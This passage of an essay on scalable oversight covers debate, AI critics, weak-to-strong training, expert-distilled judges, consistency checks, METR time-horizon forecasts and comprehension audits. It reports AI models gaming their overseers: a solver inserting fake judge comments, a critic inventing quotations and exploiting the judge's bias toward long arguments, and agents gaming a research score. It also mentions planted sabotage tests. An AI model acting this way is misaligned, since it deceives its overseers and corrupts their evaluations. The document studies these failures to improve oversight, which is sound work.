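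Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without the critic. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point higher peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

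The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won nearly every time by exploiting the judge's weakness for long arguments. When they weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. They expect that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless such limits are in place.

### AI critics

A critic can also help without a debate, by pointing out faults and leaving the judge to check them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles, using five pairs of AI models with the weaker model as judge. In three pairs, judges with a critic approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. The critic made no difference in the other two.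 A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

The pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failed pairs, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Still, the second condition fits the case of the footbridge engineer, who checked the program's warning with her own calculation.

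In the best-known study with people, from 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, partly on programs in which people had planted errors. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms, so they mainly filtered out its false reports. Jain and colleagues point out that the team did not exceed the AI's own performance.

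### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Weak-to-strong training leaves the judge's answers as they are and asks how much a better student can learn from them. A weak model, standing in for people, labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly. Researchers train a stronger model on those labels and score it by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

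where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5. A student can outdo its teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mostly show it what the task is.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

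The result didn't generalize well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

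The agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. More fundamentally, the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct labels. No such server can exist for questions that no person can answer, and without correct labels nobody can calculate the ceiling either.

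### Copying experts' judgement into an evaluator

When experts can still judge AI output but there is too much for them to read, developers can try to build a program that judges as the experts would. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Forum AI interviews senior specialists about what led them to each of their verdicts on real AI outputs. Staff turn the recurring reasons into written standards, and a second group of experts labels examples by those standards. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels about as reliably as the experts agree with one another.

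Forum AI tested the approach on AI answers about the news. Two experts' agreement on neutrality was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against their consensus. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The judge did much better than leading models without the standards on the quality of cited sources. Forum AI has an interest in the result, and the test covered only one field.

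Even an evaluator that copied expert judgment perfectly would mainly increase how much work can be reviewed. Because it would be trained to match the experts' consensus, it would repeat any error they share. An evaluator trained on the judgments of Go professionals in 2015 would have marked down the early corner invasions that Master won with a year or so later.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check starts from a rule that right answers must obey. Take a chess position without pawns in which neither side can castle. Reflecting the board left to right changes nothing that matters, so an engine should give both versions the same value. If it gives White a 70% chance in one and 40% in the other, at least one estimate is off by 15 points or more. In general, if two estimates v₁ and v₂ should be equal, then

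the larger error ≥ |v₁ − v₂| / 2.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used rules of this kind to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. Another of their rules is that a position with only one legal move must have the same value before and after that move. The engine usually satisfied the rules, but it gave some equivalent boards opposite valuations. They also found contradictions outside chess. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, and an AI model deciding on bail granted it to one defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to his record.

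Participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment came up with their own way to check the chatbot's answers. They asked it about each possible answer in a new conversation and looked for contradictions.

An engine that undervalued the same sacrifice on a board and on its reflection would still pass a consistency check that compares the two. KataGo's blind spot in Go did produce contradictory valuations within a few moves, but only after someone had steered a game into the right position. Training a model to pass the checks might also make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

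### When the model is stronger than every expert

| Method | Hardest test described above | Was the system stronger than every available expert? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining human and AI answers | an AI fact-checker more accurate than lay raters | no, more careful raters supplied the answer key |
| Debate before human judges | Claude Opus 4.5 debating before lay people | no, the researchers knew the answers |
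| Debate or critics with AI judges | maths, code and puzzles | no, all had answer keys |
| Weak-to-strong training | GPT-4 learning from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2 | no |
| Distilled expert judgement | news answers | no, experts set the standard |
| Consistency checks | a chess engine | yes, but they find only contradictions |

Only consistency checks have been tested on a system that no human can match, and they can't show that an answer is right. The case for the other methods depends on the assumption that what helps a lay person judge an expert will also help experts judge a system better than they are. Kenton and colleagues warn that their two models were similar in design and training, and that a gap between people and a superhuman system may produce different kinds of failure. Shi and colleagues say that their results don't establish what would happen with superhuman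 systems.

Human–engine chess teams showed that people with AI help can still judge engines' moves after they can no longer do so unaided. But those players could learn from game results which engine to trust, much as Bowman's participants learned from seeing the right answers.

Chess would also allow a stricter experiment than any of these. A grandmaster could judge a debate between two engines arguing for different moves, in endgames that experts are known to misplay and for which a tablebase gives the exact answer. The grandmaster would be among the best human players but still weaker than the engines, and the researchers could check every verdict against the tablebase.

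## How much time this leaves for oversight based on human judgement

Most kinds of work have no equivalent of a tablebase. Researchers testing whether debates or AI critics lead people to right answers usually have to get those answers from experts, which they can do only while experts can still judge the output. A method that nobody tests in time may still work later, but people will have little way of knowing whether it does.

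Old questions with known answers will remain available, but they will become less useful because models may have trained on the answers, and a strong model's mistakes on easy questions may not resemble its mistakes on hard ones. Success in one field also doesn't reliably predict success in another. For example, the best training method that Anthropic's automated researchers found worked much better on maths answers than on code. A general-purpose model works in hundreds of fields, and experts will lose the ability to judge it at a different time in each.

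### What has to be tested while experts know the answers

Researchers and AI companies would need to do at least the following while experts can still give reliable verdicts:

- Measure the experts themselves by planting errors in AI work of different lengths. Until somebody does, experts in most fields could lose their judgement without anyone noticing.
- Collect hard questions whose answers several experts have checked, and keep them secret. The evidence behind each answer needs keeping too. Without the raw data, nobody could have shown that AlphaFold's prediction for T1029 was better than the reference structure.
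- Try out debate, critics and other aids with top experts as judges, and compare the results with simply asking the strongest model. Most sandwiching tests have used lay people. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.
- Train programs to estimate how likely a model's work is to be right, and check the estimates against thousands of verdicts, as AlphaFold's developers did with measured structures.
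- Test a company's checks as a whole. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose going back over known defects to see how much review each one had received. They also suggest telling an AI system to sabotage experiments, to find out whether the usual checks catch it.

Grading a thousand proofs would take one expert about seven working years at First Proof's rate of about a day and a half per answer. Thirty referees could finish in ten weeks, but somebody would first have to find them and enough suitable problems.

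AI systems can't yet take over much of the design work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. But the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on these tasks. People may therefore not have to do all of this work alone for long.

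### The current pace

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the length of the task. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

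p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, so either progress has sped up or the old and new tasks aren't quite comparable.

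Measuring the best models is also getting harder. METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and longer tasks take many hours of professional work to calibrate. Two professional attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. A METR employee had doubted that the evaluation team could keep up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* points out that AI agents had already written, though imperfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

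Progress at one leading company may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It would also be wrong to halve the 3.6 months on this account, because METR calculated that figure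 from recent models, which had already benefited from any speed-up.

### How many months each multiple buys

Leike's picture of a rising line crossing a flat one had no dates. Time horizons make it possible to add some, at the price of several assumptions. Suppose that models now match experts on tasks up to a certain length and that this length doubles every D months. Suppose also that reviewers can reliably judge work up to m times as long, and that they never get any better. Models then reach the reviewers' limit after

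W = D × log₂(m) months.

The time left is again the gap divided by the rate, with the gap counted in doublings. The table uses METR's 27 hours as the task length at which models match experts. The multiples and the slower and faster doubling times are all assumptions.

| Assumed multiple (m) | Longest work reviewers can judge | Months left, doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7.2 months | Every 1.8 months |
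| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54 hours | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 108 hours | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 270 hours | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| 30 | 810 hours | 18 | 35 | 9 |
| 100 | 2,700 hours | 24 | 48 | 12 |

At the current pace, reviewers can keep judging AI output for a year after parity if they can judge work ten times as long as AI can do at parity (m = 10), and for two years if they can judge work a hundred times as long (m = 100). Nobody has measured m for any kind of work. Where experts couldn't judge reliably even before parity, as with close poker decisions, m is below 1 and they can't judge AI output reliably for any period after parity.

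Reviewers may get better, of course, if AI helps them. If the length of work they can judge doubles every R months, the formula becomes

W = log₂(m) / (1/D − 1/R).

With m = 10 and D = 3.6, help that doubles the reviewers' limit every 7.2 months (R = 7.2) would extend the window from one year to two. If R were 3.6 or less, the models would never catch up with that limit. Scalable oversight aims for this outcome. However, Engels found that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows.

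METR's doubling time is more certain than its horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large moves the date by more than four months if the reviewers' limit is a fixed number of hours, but makes no difference if the limit is a multiple of the horizon.

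Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. No comparable evidence exists for tasks of 270 or 2,700 hours, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations well beyond anything METR has tested.

A bigger doubt is whether the 27-hour figure holds outside a test. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation from METR's trend with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

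The difference is smaller at 50% success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although they fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The 46% result suggests a horizon of around three hours, a ninth of METR's 27. If reviewers' limit is fixed in hours, starting from the shorter horizon adds about 11 months to every entry in the 3.6-month column. Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the extrapolations assume, which would add more time. But some real tasks fail because the request was unclear or the idea was never going to work, and a better model wouldn't fix that.

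### Signs that judgement is already strained

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of these were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human experts' solutions.

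People could confirm the model's corrections, so assisted judgement still worked, but the answer key was a weak point. If, say, four of the 50 official answers had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 92%, and a weaker model that shared the experts' mistakes could have scored higher. Researchers tend to recheck answers where the model and the key disagree, so they are likely to miss mistakes that both share. This will matter more if experts and models learn from the same textbooks.

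Reviewers of AI-written code face a different problem, which is its volume. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run many automated agents. Private code at AI companies may get more attention. Comments are also an imperfect measure of how carefully people review code, since cleaner code needs fewer of them.

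Statements from inside the companies suggest the same trend, though. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research driven by models, and that he himself barely looked at raw code any more. A pseudonymous colleague, roon, recalled that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude did most of a task from start to finish while a person supervised and approved the results, though the definition doesn't require the person to understand them.

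It may be sensible to stop reading the code that AI writes. Decades ago, programmers stopped reading the machine code that their compilers produce, and Chan and colleagues use the comparison with compilers to explain how automation can let people control more complex systems. But compiler bugs are rare, and a compiler translates exact instructions, whereas an AI agent has to guess at much of what its user wants. OpenAI's staff have shifted their judgement from code to results. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

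Reviewers can also lose skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they didn't finish significantly faster on average. If using AI weakens professional reviewers' skills too, the flat line in Leike's picture should slope downwards, and every window in the table is too long.

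### Making people explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test whether people at AI companies still understand what they approve. The auditors would need expert technical knowledge and long-term access to the company. They would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study the code, experiments and records before telling the team. They would then give the team too little notice to learn what it doesn't already know.

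In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to produce answers. Nobody has to explain how a neural network works internally beyond what the field understands.

If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release systems and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not be punished, so that they have less reason to bluff.

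Auditors can look at only a sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 17 audits in a quarter, the chance that at least one fails is 99% if 25% of the work would fail an audit, but 58% if 5% would. The audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single important change that people misunderstood. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and suggest choosing some audits by warning signs, such as code that no person seems to have reviewed.

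Companies will most likely object to the delay. If people have to understand everything important before release, work can go no faster than people can learn it, and a company that accepts this alone will fall behind its rivals. The requirement is partly meant to slow work down, so the objection is an argument for a rule that binds every company.

People can also understand how a result was reached and still be wrong about it. Geoffrey Chang's team could probably have explained in detail how it arrived at the structure of MsbA, and would still have missed the two swapped columns. A researcher who learned about the work from a model's own summary could give fluent answers that repeat the model's mistakes. Auditors would learn more about a team's judgement by planting an error in the work and asking the team to find it than by holding an oral examination. Even so, Bodkin and colleagues point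 out that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automation measure whether staff understand the results. Regular audits would at least record when that understanding began to fail.

### Slower and faster forecasts

Some researchers expect much more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in people and organisations will matter more for AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

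Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. This fits the second claim. Newsroom America reports that METR's models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If AI progress on open-ended work lags behind, experts in those fields will outperform the models for longer, and researchers will have more time to run sandwiching tests, which need such experts. Slow adoption of AI gives a hospital or a ministry longer to decide how far to rely on its advice, but it doesn't help the experts who have to judge that advice. It also does little to slow the AI companies, which already use their own models for most of their coding.

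Forecasts of when AI will match experts differ by decades:

| Source | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | its own goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, November 2026 | matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher, November 2026 | about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, through an intelligence explosion; full automation around 2040 (median) |
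| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens this century |

Patel gave his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and Erdil gave his in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, which were a major reason Patel changed his mind.

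The forecasts disagree less than they seem to. The date of a milestone that covers every occupation depends on the slowest one, so a median of 2050 is compatible with AI passing the experts in many fields before 2030. More importantly, all four forecasts are about when AI reaches parity, while how long people can judge its output after that depends on how fast models are improving at the time. A later date gives people more time to prepare, but the period in which they can still judge could be short, as it was in Go.

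OpenAI's goal, set for March 2028, can be roughly checked against the table. That date is about 16 months after METR's November measurements, or four and a half doublings at the current pace. Reviewers would still be within their limit then only if they could judge work about 20 times as long as the tasks on which models match experts today.

### Which case open-ended work resembles

We can't use a test suite or proof checker to tell whether a research strategy or policy advice is good. Luck affects how both turn out, as it does in poker, so their quality depends on what was likely when they were proposed. Poker players can reduce the effect of luck by playing hundreds of thousands of hands, but a government may reform its pension system only once in twenty years. AIVAT can't help either, because it requires exact probabilities, like those of the cards in poker.

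Expert review of such work looks more like review of software quality. Maintainers often rejected changes that their own projects had once merged, and there was no way to show which verdict was wrong. If a new evaluation method agreed with expert reviewers 70% of the time, nobody could tell whether it was better or worse than they are.

Mathematical proof is the most hopeful comparison, since a policy paper also sets out its reasons. A reviewer can check its arithmetic, follow its logic and look up its sources, and the First Proof referees showed how well specialists do this. But a proof's conclusion follows from its steps, while whether advice on interest rates is right, for example, depends on how millions of people will react, which a reviewer can't confirm by reading the paper. Experts will probably go on catching false citations and broken arguments for some time after parity, but they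 may never have been able to judge reliably between two strategies that both look sensible.

Researchers can still get some ground truth for these choices by breaking them into questions whose answers can later be observed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A laboratory can check such a prediction by testing both ideas. It could occasionally check larger decisions too, by funding the project its advisers rejected as well as the one they chose. Governments have fewer such chances, because they can score advisers on forecasts that come due within a year, but many of the effects they care about take far longer to appear.
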